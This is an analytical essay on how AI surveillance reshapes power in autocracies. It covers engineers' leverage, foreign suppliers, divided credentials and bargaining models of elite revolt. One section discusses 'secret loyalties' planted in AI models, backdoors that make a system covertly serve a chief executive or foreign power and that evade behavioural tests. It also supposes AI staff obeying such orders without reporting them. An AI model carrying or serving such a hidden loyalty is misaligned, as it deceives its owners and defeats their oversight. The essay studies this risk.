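An engineer can bargain for that 12 only by letting the ruler know that he could switch the system off. Secretly delaying alerts works only if nobody suspects it, so he cannot demand anything from the ruler in return for not doing it. A sensible ruler would try to keep his engineers content before any of them made a threat.

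### What Russia gave its programmers

Gunitsky finds evidence of this in Russia. When IT specialists began to flee after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the Kremlin gave tech workers deferments from conscription, exempted their firms from taxes and subsidized their mortgages. When Putin ordered mobilization seven months later, IT workers received full waivers. Even so, the digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, estimated in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT workers had left and not returned.

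These terms were generous if an AI system needs only a few engineers. Gunitsky's explanation is that a regime cannot know in advance which engineers it will need and cannot train replacements quickly, so it has to hold on to the whole talent pool. If 50 out of 500,000 programmers will turn out to be essential, a state that cannot identify those 50 has to reward all 500,000.

The episode is good evidence that programmers who can leave the country can get money and exemptions from an autocrat, but weaker evidence about praetorians. Most of them worked on things like banking apps and ordinary computer networks, which a country under sanctions would have wanted to protect even without AI. They also gained no say in who ruled Russia. Meng and colleagues would call the programmers' privileges spoils, because the state can take them back, and it has taken back some of them. In 2024 it stopped offering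 the IT mortgage in Moscow and St Petersburg, and in 2025 it began taxing IT firms' profits, though at a reduced rate.

An autocrat can also force engineers to work. Stalin made many of the Soviet Union's best engineers work in prison design bureaus, where Andrei Tupolev led the design of a successful bomber. Stalin could easily check whether a plane flew. A surveillance system is harder to check, because one that ignores a plot looks the same as one that has found nothing to report. Coercion is therefore least useful for the work that would make AI engineers dangerous to him.

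### Firms and officials

Engineers usually work for a company that controls the model weights and chips and employs the staff who know the system. Its managers can act for all the staff, which makes a joint threat much easier to organize. Gunitsky notes that even in China, private companies such as DeepSeek and Baidu, rather than party or state agencies, build the most advanced models.

So far China's leaders have had little trouble controlling their technology companies. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, criticized financial regulators in a speech. Within two weeks the authorities had halted a stock-market listing that would have raised more than $30 billion for his payments company, Ant Group. China has several capable AI developers, so its leaders can punish one and hire another. A smaller autocracy with only one developer would have to be more careful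 about punishing it.

How much a firm's leaders can demand also depends on whether the product works without them. Pavel Durov, who founded the Russian social network VKontakte, said he had refused to give the security services information about the organizers of protest groups in Ukraine. He lost control of the company in 2014 and left Russia, and the site kept running under owners friendlier to the Kremlin. An AI system that needed frequent retraining by people who understood it would be harder to take over, though a regime could still replace the firm's leaders and keep the staff.

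Some officials hold credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let them read the system's data, change its settings or approve an update. These officials resemble the old security chiefs more than the engineers do, and they need little technical skill to mislead the ruler. For example, somebody has to choose the threshold that Anastasopoulos and Lian describe, and could choose one that misleads the ruler.

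Suppose a system scores 200 senior figures for disloyalty and alerts the ruler to anyone above 70. Twelve people score above 70, and three of them are plotting. An official who raises the threshold to 80 cuts the list to four. The ruler gets fewer false alarms and may even be grateful, but the list now omits two of the three plotters. If the ruler later discovers the change, the official can say he was improving the system's accuracy.

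### Suppliers abroad

Most autocracies cannot build an advanced model, so many of the engineers they rely on will work for foreign companies. The most prominent example is the United Arab Emirates, which wants AI agents to run half of the federal government's operations. OpenAI and Oracle, an American cloud-computing company, will operate its flagship AI project, a giant data center in Abu Dhabi. Both companies must follow American law. Gunitsky concludes that a Gulf monarchy's "digital praetorians", the people who run its AI systems, would answer partly to the American government.

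The Emirates have some leverage too, because the data center needs their land, electricity and money. They could seize the building, but they would lose the engineers and the updates, and probably further shipments of American chips.

Foreigners might also be safer than local engineers because they are less likely to want to replace the ruler, which also made foreign guards attractive to Byzantine emperors. In 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid a company run by Erik Prince, an American security contractor, half a billion dollars to build a foreign battalion that could put down internal revolts. An OpenAI engineer is even less likely than a hired soldier to want power there. But a government that falls out with Washington has to worry about the supplier as well as its staff.

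In June 2026, a US export-control order led Anthropic to switch off two models. According to Schneier (2026), in *Essays*, the government acted three days after the company released one of them, Fable, and Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not tell foreigners from Americans. The order is strong evidence that Washington can cut off a foreign customer at short notice, but weak evidence of how much damage a cutoff would do, because few governments can have depended on a model released three days earlier. A ministry that had kept its staff could probably have managed for the 18 days the controls lasted, or switched to another model.

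Even the United States, a democracy far less dependent on any one company, worries about a supplier's control over the AI models it uses. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, according to The Next Web (October 2026). The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026). A California court had ruled in August that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

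An autocrat with the same worry would not have to argue the case in court. But a ruler whose government runs on one foreign model may have to accept the developer's conditions, whereas the Pentagon can turn to other American developers.

### Loyalties hidden in a model

An operator could help a plot without being at work on the day if the system already served someone else. Forethought uses the term "secret loyalty" for an AI system that appears to serve its owner while pursuing another person's interests. A whole AI workforce can derive from a few systems, so someone who corrupted those few could control all of it.

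A foreign adversary or a government official might plant such a loyalty, but Forethought thinks the leaders of AI projects pose the greatest risk. A chief executive who had replaced his staff with obedient AI systems could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and no other human would have to know. That generation would design later ones, and eventually an army might buy robots with the same hidden loyalty.

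Forethought recommends that auditors examine the model, its training data and the code that trained it, though it expects a well-hidden loyalty to be very difficult to detect. Behavioral tests might miss it. If the loyalty affected the model's behavior in only one situation in a million, 10,000 random tests would have about a 1% chance of finding it. An autocrat would also have to trust the auditors, who are engineers too. Researchers built the sleeper agents described earlier on purpose, so nobody knows how often a ruler would face a real hidden loyalty, but the possibility alone might make him distrust a system that was working properly.

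### Switching a system off does not put anyone in power

Engineers who can cut off a ruler's information still need someone to take his place. In 2008 Terry Childs, a network engineer for the city of San Francisco, refused to give his superiors the passwords to the network that carried much of the city government's data. He had complete control of the network, but nobody with any authority supported him. The police arrested him, the network kept running, and a little over a week later he gave the passwords to the mayor from jail.

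In 68 AD, a commander of Rome's praetorian guard promised his men a large bonus if they abandoned Nero for Galba, a governor already in revolt. They did, and Nero killed himself. Galba then refused to pay, and the following January the guards helped one of his disappointed allies overthrow and kill him. Digital praetorians could abandon a ruler too, but they would need a general with armed men to overthrow one by force. If Lian is right that henchmen can still defect, they should be able to find one.

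A plotter with the engineers' help would know when the ruler was unaware of the plot, and the ruler might go on believing that his capital was quiet until the tanks arrived. In the one-year example, suppose that disloyal engineers raise the chance of a successful revolt from 0.2 to 0.5. The least the plotters would accept then rises from 4 to 40, more than the 28 they could claim before the ruler bought any AI, so the ruler would have been better off without the system.

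A ruler can limit this danger by keeping some sources of information outside the software. If the dashboard shows nothing unusual, he can still call a governor. He is most vulnerable when he has dismissed everyone whose account he could check against the dashboard.

Engineers who have helped a general take power are also in a better position than Myerson's captains, whom a ruler no longer needs once the battle is over. The AI system still needs maintenance after the coup, so if the new ruler cheats the engineers, they could let it fail again. They keep this leverage until he finds others who understand the system.

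### Dividing the keys

A ruler can make this kind of betrayal harder. Engineers who want to deceive him usually have to act together, and he can watch them with their own tools. Programmers also leave a fuller record of their work than the civil servants in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, because software can log every change and who made it.

Even with a complete log, a ruler cannot always tell sabotage from an ordinary fault. Suppose that over 1,000 weeks a system fails by accident in 100 and an engineer sabotages it in 10. Only one failure in 11 is deliberate. A ruler who punished the engineer in charge after every failure would mostly punish innocent people, and the best engineers would look for jobs elsewhere.

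A better approach is to prevent anyone from acting alone. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked as a system administrator for the US National Security Agency, copied a very large number of secret documents. The agency then required two people to be present for certain sensitive work. It also said it would cut its system administrators by about 90% and automate much of their work.

The earlier selectorate example suggests how much such a rule could save an autocrat. When any one of ten supporters could hand the AI systems to a rival, keeping them all loyal cost about 200, twice the country's revenue. If a handover took two supporters, the rival would have to split his offer between them, and the leader's bill would fall to about 100. It would be 67 if the rival needed three and 40 if he needed five. Dividing the credentials could therefore make the supporters' loyalty affordable,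 provided the operators do not learn to trust one another.

However, anyone whose approval the system requires can also withhold it. Suppose three officials control updates and each has an independent 5% chance of being disloyal.

| Who can approve an update | Chance that disloyal officials can push through a harmful update | Chance that they can block a necessary one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 14% | 0.01% |
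| Any two of the three | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Only all three together | 0.01% | 14% |

Requiring every signature nearly removes the danger of betrayal but lets any one official block work on the system by refusing to sign. The middle arrangement seems best for most rulers. A ruler who fears a coup more than a breakdown might still prefer unanimity, even though the system would often go without repairs.

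Rulers can also buy two systems from separate teams and compare them, much as Hafez al-Asad kept several intelligence agencies that watched one another. If each team independently had a 10% chance of hiding a plot, the chance that both would hide it would be 1%. Forethought advises democracies to buy military AI from several independent providers so that nobody can use it to stage a coup, and an autocrat could do the same to protect himself. The systems have to be truly separate, because two that used the same underlying model might share a hidden loyalty, and two American suppliers would both have to obey an export order from Washington. A ruler worried about foreign governments would do better to pair an American system with a Chinese one, if both countries allowed it.

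Rotating staff also prevents engineers from building up private control, but it gives them less time to use what they learn, so the ruler again trades competence for loyalty. If an engineer needs six months to understand a system, he spends a quarter of a two-year posting learning it, or half if the ruler moves him after one year.

### When AI does the engineers' work

The staff may also shrink. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae (October 2026). Its engineers increasingly direct and review this work. If AI can do most of the programming at a leading developer, it can probably do much of the maintenance on a police database.

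Estimates of how many people an AI state would need differ widely, partly because they cover different tasks. Gunitsky is referring to the few engineers who keep a system running. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a forum post, describes a future in which the most effective nations organize around tens or hundreds of powerful technology leaders who can motivate thousands or tens of thousands of exceptionally skilled AI engineers. A country that wants the world's best models might need that many, but a dictator who only wants to run an existing one needs far fewer.

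AI is also less able to do the researchers' work than the programmers'. The research group Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that it had asked two advanced models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one, and they achieved 15% and 2% of the human method's gain. Two newer models that already knew of the method did better but still did not fully solve the task. A regime that can do without new methods could therefore automate its operators earlier than a leading developer could automate its scientists.

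Having fewer operators helps the ruler most when any one of them could betray him. In the selectorate example, he needed about 200 to keep ten such people loyal. Three would cost 60 and one would cost 20, so he could afford to make them rich. This assumes he and any rival could choose from 1,000 qualified people. If only one person in the country could run the systems, every possible ruler would need that person, who could demand the whole budget of 100.

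A small staff also has drawbacks for the ruler. Three people are easier to watch than 300, but they can also agree on a plot more easily. In a large staff, an engineer whose manager asks him to plant a secret loyalty in an AI system may refuse, or tell the ruler in the hope of a reward. AI systems that follow the manager's orders would do neither, so a ruler who let his technology chief automate the department would lose his best chance of hearing about a betrayal.

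If AI reviewed the code as well as writing it, the ruler would depend less on the engineers' honesty and more on the AI's obedience. He might prefer that, since a machine is not a rival for power. But someone would still have to write the reviewing system's instructions, and the ruler probably could not check those any better than he could check the code.

### Somebody has to hold the controls

Even if few engineers remain, an AI system that serves a regime needs at least one person who can change its instructions, stop it and decide whose orders it follows. The ruler could try to be that person by keeping the only master key, perhaps on a device he carries, and letting everyone else make routine changes that he can reverse.

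He would still need help. An engineer has to make the device, and a ruler who cannot read code would need someone to explain what a proposed change would do before he approved it. He also cannot always be available. On March 1, 1953, Stalin did not come out of his rooms, and his guards were too frightened to disturb him until late that evening, when they found him on the floor after a stroke. Doctors did not reach him until the next morning, and he never recovered. If he alone had been able to give orders to the police and the army's machines, nobody could legitimately have commanded either after his stroke.

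A ruler could avoid this by giving a second key to someone who would take over if he fell ill. That person would have the means to replace him and a reason to declare him unfit. Many monarchs would choose a son, though Sultan Said of Oman's son overthrew him. Dividing the second key among several people would make it harder for any one of them to replace the ruler, but he would have to keep the members of this small council loyal.

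## Would the allies let their leverage go?

A leader who wanted to rule through a few engineers would first have to deal with his current allies. His generals and ministers still have their troops and offices while he is buying the systems meant to replace them, and many of them can foresee that these systems will weaken them. Some may decide to overthrow him while they still can.

The leader could promise to go on paying his allies, but nothing would make him keep the promise once the AI systems worked. Political scientists call this the problem of shifting power. They have studied it mostly between states, where a declining country may attack a rising one even though a peaceful settlement would leave both better off.

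### A two-year bargain

The one-year example from earlier needs only a second year to show the problem. Each year the country produces a pot of 100. A failed revolt still costs the allies 20, but a successful one in the first year now wins them both years' pots. If money next year counts as much as money now, that revolt is worth

200*p* − 20(1 − *p*).

The leader cannot expel the allies in this version. He can only pay them or wait for them to weaken.

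At *p* = 0.4, a revolt in the first year is worth 68 to the allies. If their odds will stay the same, they know they can claim 28 in the second year, so the leader only has to pay them 40 in the first. If AI will cut their odds to 0.1 by the second year, a revolt then would lose them money on average, and the leader will pay them nothing that year. He must therefore pay them all 68 in the first year.

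| Odds of a successful revolt this year | Odds next year | Value of revolting now | Leader must pay now | Leader pays next year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 68 | 40 | 28 | Deal, and he keeps 132 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 68 | 68 | 0 | Deal, and he keeps 132 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 112 | 60 | 52 | Deal, and he keeps 88 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 112 | 96 | 16 | Deal, and he keeps 88 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 112 | 112 | 0 | Revolt, since he has only 100 |

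The leader keeps 132 in both of the first two rows. He gains nothing here from AI that the allies expect, because they charge him for it in advance. If he could hide it, he would pay 40 in the first year and nothing in the second, and keep 160. This gives him good reason to be secretive and the allies good reason to suspect every contract he signs.

In the last row the allies revolt even though everyone knows the odds and a revolt is wasteful. The leader could avoid it by giving them 100 now and 12 next year, but next year he would have no reason to pay the 12. The political scientist Robert Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* gives the general rule that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting. In the last row, avoiding a revolt saves only 8 on average (a 40% chance of losing 20), while surviving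 the first year without one raises what the leader can count on from 80 to 100.

### When AI is most dangerous to introduce

The table suggests that a leader should worry when his allies are strong and the change is fast. Allies with odds of 0.6 will accept a fall to 0.3 if he pays them nearly everything this year, but not a fall to 0.1.

The danger of revolt grows, though, as the allies look further ahead than two years. With a third year, allies whose odds are about to fall from 0.4 to 0.1 could gain 108 by revolting now and only 2 by revolting a year later. The leader would have to pay them 106 in the first year to prevent a revolt, which is more than that year's pot, so they revolt too. If they expected to share power for ten years, he could cut their odds only to about 0.34 in the first year without a revolt, even if he gave them that year's whole pot.

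The arithmetic is the same if there are two years but AI doubles the second year's pot. Allies who seize power now would collect those gains themselves, so they demand a larger payment to stand aside. Powell's *Monopolizing Violence and Consolidating Power* reaches a similar conclusion about governments trying to disarm their opponents. If peace and security would bring only small economic gains, the government buys the opposition off and eliminates it as fast as it peacefully can. If the gains are large, it may have to fight. An autocrat who boasts that AI will make the country rich also gives his allies more reason to overthrow him.

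A slump makes revolt more likely, because the leader can only hand over what he has. If the first year's pot fell to 40, a revolt would be worth 44 to allies with a 0.4 chance of success, which is more than he could pay. Powell notes that loans or foreign aid would ease the problem. In the last row of the table, a lender could prevent the revolt by paying the allies 12, then collect from the leader a year later. Rulers of oil producers with large savings are therefore better placed to automate their governments than rulers who are nearly bankrupt.

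All this depends on what the allies believe. If a salesman convinces them that a new system will expose every plot, they may revolt even if it hardly works. They may not notice a software update to an existing camera network, though a data center or a regiment of robots is hard to hide.

The closest evidence comes from leaders who created new armed forces to counterbalance the army. In *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018), the political scientist Erica De Bruin found that coups against rulers with such forces are less likely to succeed, mainly because some soldiers have an incentive to resist the coup. But creating a new force raised the odds of a coup attempt the next year. De Bruin compiled data on security forces in 110 countries over fifty years, according to Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions*. In Ghana, Kwame Nkrumah built up a presidential guard that the regular army resented, and army and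 police officers overthrew him in February 1966 while he was abroad.

The pattern matches the prediction from the two-year example that the danger is greatest after a leader announces a rival force and before that force can fight. But leaders may create these forces because they already expect a coup, which would produce the same pattern. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État* reports that De Bruin found only weak links between military strength and either coup success or counterbalancing, so the army's strength probably doesn't explain the results.

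Powell is cautious about how often shifting power causes conflict. His condition seems to require a very large change, and rivals can offset some of it by spending more on weapons. The best statistical evidence he cites comes from American state politics, where parties that expect to lose control make their policies harder to reverse. A few seats can change who controls a legislature, but Powell says it is much less clear what could shift power that fast where institutions are weak. A change in foreign support is one possibility. He cites James Fearon and David Laitin's close study of 30 randomly chosen civil wars, in which such changes tended to end the fighting.

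AI might be another cause, since a foreign company could give a regime a working surveillance system, or take it away, within weeks. The allies would then have reason to watch the supplier as closely as the leader. If they expected Washington to cut off the leader's access next year, they would do better to wait.

### When sharing power is the threat

A leader who wants to calm his allies could give them more power instead of more money, for example by putting one of them in charge of defense. That ally could then use the post to overthrow him. *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Paine, 2024) describes this danger. In Chad, a 1979 agreement divided the presidency, the vice presidency and the defense ministry among the three main warring parties. Before they had merged their armies, the minister of defense attacked the government with his own troops, and in 1982 he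 won.

In Paine's model, a ruler may knowingly provoke a revolt to avoid sharing power. Suppose a revolt destroys a quarter of a pot of 100, and the allies would win 60% of the time if he shared nothing. Fighting leaves him a 40% chance of the remaining 75, or 30 on average. If sharing power would raise the allies' odds to 80%, he would have to give them 60 to prevent a revolt and would keep 40, so he shares. If it would raise their odds to 95%, he would keep only about 29, so he would rather fight now.

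Both sides could get a better deal in that last case. The allies could accept a seat in government and promise not to exploit all the strength it gave them. But they cannot bind themselves either, so the leader has no reason to trust them.

Paine also finds that allies may accept a temporary bonus because they hope for a permanent share later. The ruler is then tempted to delay granting it, and sometimes the allies lose patience and revolt, although both sides would have preferred to share power.

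Whether the allies accept temporary payments also depends on how often they can threaten him. With the values Paine uses to illustrate the model, temporary payments are enough if the allies can revolt at least 35% of the time. If they can revolt less often, they won't accept them, because they expect nothing in the long stretches between opportunities. AI that made plotting difficult most of the time could therefore make allies insist on permanent terms whenever they did get a chance to revolt.

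This leaves the leader little room for error. Buying AI that only he controls may frighten strong allies into revolting, and giving them too much control over it may leave him worse off than if he had fought them.

### Why strong allies often do nothing

The discussion so far has assumed that the allies act as one person, who would strike as soon as it was worthwhile. But real coalitions often let a leader take power from them. *Strong elites, weak resistance* (2026), an article in *Rationality and Society*, distinguishes coalitions too weak to stop a power grab from those that could push back, and treats the strong ones' weak resistance as a collective action problem.

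A simple version of that problem is free-riding. Suppose ten allies share an income of 28, or 2.8 each, and the leader tries to take it all. Each ally who resists raises the chance of stopping him by ten percentage points and takes a risk he would give up 1 to avoid. If all ten resist, they stop him, and each is 1.8 better off than if nobody had resisted. But one ally's resistance raises his own expected income by only 0.28, because the other nine receive most of the benefit. Since 0.28 is less than 1, each ally leaves the risk to the others, and nobody resists.

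With only five allies, each would have 5.6 at stake. If the five could stop the leader as surely as the ten could, each ally who resisted would raise the chance of stopping him by 20 percentage points. That is worth 1.12 to the ally, just enough to make him resist. A leader who used AI to get by with five allies might therefore find them harder to cheat than ten. He might do better to keep a large coalition in which each member waits for the others to resist.

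An ally who expects to replace the leader has more to gain than the other allies and may be willing to start a revolt. But he will have difficulty recruiting people who remember what happened to earlier plotters. In 1957 Vyacheslav Molotov, Georgi Malenkov and Lazar Kaganovich tried to remove Khrushchev, and when they failed the Party drove them out of politics. After a failed coup against Ethiopia's emperor, Haile Selassie, in 1960, the state executed several of the officers behind it.

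Allies may also help the leader remove one of their own. In the earlier example of four rivals, three could coexist because each feared being eliminated next. This fear restrains them less when the outcome of a fight is uncertain. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) models three people who share the spoils of office according to their power. Any two may join forces against the third, even though they foresee turning on each other afterwards. In other cases, two fight while the third stays out. A general might help the leader automate the interior ministry, knowing the army could be next, because he expects to be stronger by then.

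Coalitions also weaken as their members age. According to research on China's three leadership transitions since Mao, summarized in The World (2022), an old guard can restrain a leader only if its members trust one another and can coordinate. The elders who had checked Hu Jintao in his first years were old and often retired by the time Xi Jinping succeeded him in 2012, and Xi had room to consolidate power. If senior allies rely on personal contacts built up over decades, a leader can wait for them to retire and use AI for the work their successors would have done.

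War may give the leader another opportunity. *The onset of civil armed conflicts and personalization of power in dictatorships* (2026) argues that the outbreak of a civil war temporarily changes what elites want and what they can do, which lets dictators take more personal control. An emergency would also give the leader a plausible excuse to install surveillance quickly. The two-year example suggests that doing so is risky if the allies still command strong forces, unless they fear the rebels more than the leader.

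### Taking power in small steps

A leader can weaken his allies without waiting for them to make mistakes. Cheung (2024), in *Trajectories of Authoritarian Consolidation*, argues that constrained leaders often dismantle a strong elite through a series of small moves, each of which makes the next one safer. Cheung sorts these moves by how much they disturb the balance of power. Leaders can first reassign or dismiss individuals, which attracts the least attention, then change the institutions, and finally take powers for themselves.

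The example of ten allies shows why this can work. Suppose each ally adds 0.04 to the chance that a revolt succeeds, so together they have a 0.4 chance and can claim 28, or 2.8 each. The leader replaces them with AI one at a time, and those he replaces lose their troops and offices. He keeps paying the rest 2.8 each.

| Allies left | Odds of a successful revolt | Value of a revolt | What he pays them |
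|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 | 28 | 28 |
| 8 | 0.32 | 18.4 | 22.4 |
| 6 | 0.24 | 8.8 | 16.8 |
| 4 | 0.16 | Less than nothing | 11.2, until he stops |

After the first dismissal, the remaining allies always receive more than a revolt would bring them that year. When four are left, they would lose by revolting, and the leader can stop paying them. Allies who looked ahead would revolt while there were still ten. But each may hope to be among the last four, and none can be sure that the leader intends to keep dismissing allies.

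Cheung's main case is Anwar Sadat, who became president of Egypt in 1970 after Gamal Abdel Nasser died. Powerful colleagues chose Sadat because they thought he would be easy to manipulate, and American diplomats expected him to last a few weeks. He began by appointing a mild-mannered, little-known bureaucrat who would not alarm his colleagues. Over six years he hollowed out the ruling party, the Arab Socialist Union, by targeting the people who ran it.

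Sadat also made larger moves. In May 1971 he arrested his main rivals, including the interior minister. By Sadat's own account, a police officer had brought him recordings that exposed their plans. The rivals controlled the surveillance but lost because one of the people with access to the tapes preferred Sadat.

Leaders who move too openly can fail. Le Kha Phieu became head of Vietnam's Communist Party as a compromise candidate and tried to change its rules so he could also be president. Three former leaders persuaded the Central Committee to lower the age limit for its members, which ruled him out of a second term, and he lost his post in 2001.

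Cheung tested the argument on more than 350 authoritarian leaders, using data on eight tactics and a statistical model of how leaders move from one type of strategy to another. The strategies follow one another in patterns that outside circumstances alone do not explain. This supports the idea that one move makes another easier, but it is weaker evidence that leaders plan the sequence. A leader who dismissed a minister for ordinary reasons and met no resistance might become bolder without having planned further moves.

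AI suits this gradual approach because a ministry usually adopts it through many separate, routine decisions. The leader can reassign a few analysts after the software arrives, then create an office to manage data from several ministries, and then have that office report to him. By the time he takes direct control, the allies who might have objected have probably lost the staff who could have warned them.

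### What the allies could ask for

If the allies notice early enough that they are losing leverage, they might bargain over the AI systems as well as their pay. No ruling coalition has publicly negotiated such terms, so theory is the main guide to how they would work.

| Term | What the allies gain | How the leader could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Joint keys | A veto over updates and changes to the system's instructions | Run an unlocked copy somewhere else |
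| Shared access | The reports he receives, including those about his own appointments | Keep a private system that they cannot see |
| Inspection | A chance for their own engineers to examine the model, its logs and its data | Show them one model and use another |
| A right to halt | The ability to stop a system that he turns on them | Remove the switch before acting |
| Separate systems | Machines under their own command | Withhold money, chips or updates |

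Joint keys would work much like the divided credentials that protect a leader from disloyal operators, except that the allies would hold some of the keys. A general would get little protection from keys held by three officials the leader chose, but more from a key held by an officer who answers to the general, because the leader could not easily order that officer to approve an update.

Inspection also needs technical help. When the allies approve a model, their engineers could compute a fingerprint of its file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. They could later use it to check whether the police were still running the approved version. It would not help them detect a second model in another building, so they would also need to know where the chips were and what data the chips received.

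Data might be the easiest thing for the allies to withhold. Even if the leader copies a model to a private server, it still needs phone records, bank transfers and personnel files. If the army kept its own files, he would know less about officers than about everyone else. The counties that switched off Zero Trust obstructed it partly by withholding data.

Some of these terms help a plotter more than others. Separate systems let each ally defend himself, but they also give him something like a private army. A right to halt the machines seems more defensive because it doesn't let an ally order them to arrest anyone, though if the same machines guard the palace, switching them off could be the first step in a coup. The leader might therefore let allies halt the system that investigates officials but not the one that protects him.

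### Would the terms enforce themselves?

Terms like these could prevent a revolt. In the two-year example, allies with odds of 0.6 revolt if AI will cut those odds to 0.1 next year, which leaves the leader with 80 on average. If joint control kept the odds at 0.3 instead, he could pay the allies 96 now and 16 next year and keep 88, so he would benefit from limiting his own AI.

A year later the ruler has already paid the 96 and would rather not pay the 16. Suppose he can try to remove the limits in secret. If the allies find out in time, they revolt with a 30% chance of success, and he keeps 70 on average. If they don't, he keeps 100. Honoring the deal leaves him 84, so it holds only if the allies have at least a 53% chance of finding out in time.

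The allies therefore need to be able to respond before the leader finishes breaking the deal. In Meng and colleagues' terms, the deal needs coercive enforcement, since the leader could ignore a committee. If the allies have already handed their troops over to the system, noticing a breach won't help them. They would be better off keeping enough officers outside the system to act, even if that is less efficient.

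Paine reaches a related result in an extension of the model, where a ruler who has shared power may later get a chance to take it back. He always takes that chance, and allies who expect such chances to come too often won't accept any deal. Giving them more power can make these chances rarer and so make a deal possible. But it also improves their odds in a revolt, so whether the deal survives depends on which effect is stronger.

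The Soviet leadership made something close to a joint-control agreement over surveillance. Stalin had used the secret police against his colleagues, and after he died they feared that Beria would do the same. They arrested Beria in June 1953 and later placed a new agency, the KGB, under the Party's collective leadership. The Party restricted the KGB's power to investigate senior officials without approval. For decades, leaders who lost a power struggle were usually removed from office rather than killed.

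The agreement protected Khrushchev's colleagues better than it protected him. In October 1964 the KGB's chairman, Vladimir Semichastny, sided with Brezhnev and the others plotting to remove Khrushchev. The KGB controlled his bodyguards, and he had no secret police of his own to warn him.

A modern politburo could adopt the same rule and forbid an AI system to build files on its members without a vote, but compliance would be harder to check. Officers had to leave their desks to follow a minister or open his mail, and some of them might warn him. A system that already holds everyone's phone and bank records can search them in seconds, and the minister would learn of the search only if his own people could read the logs.
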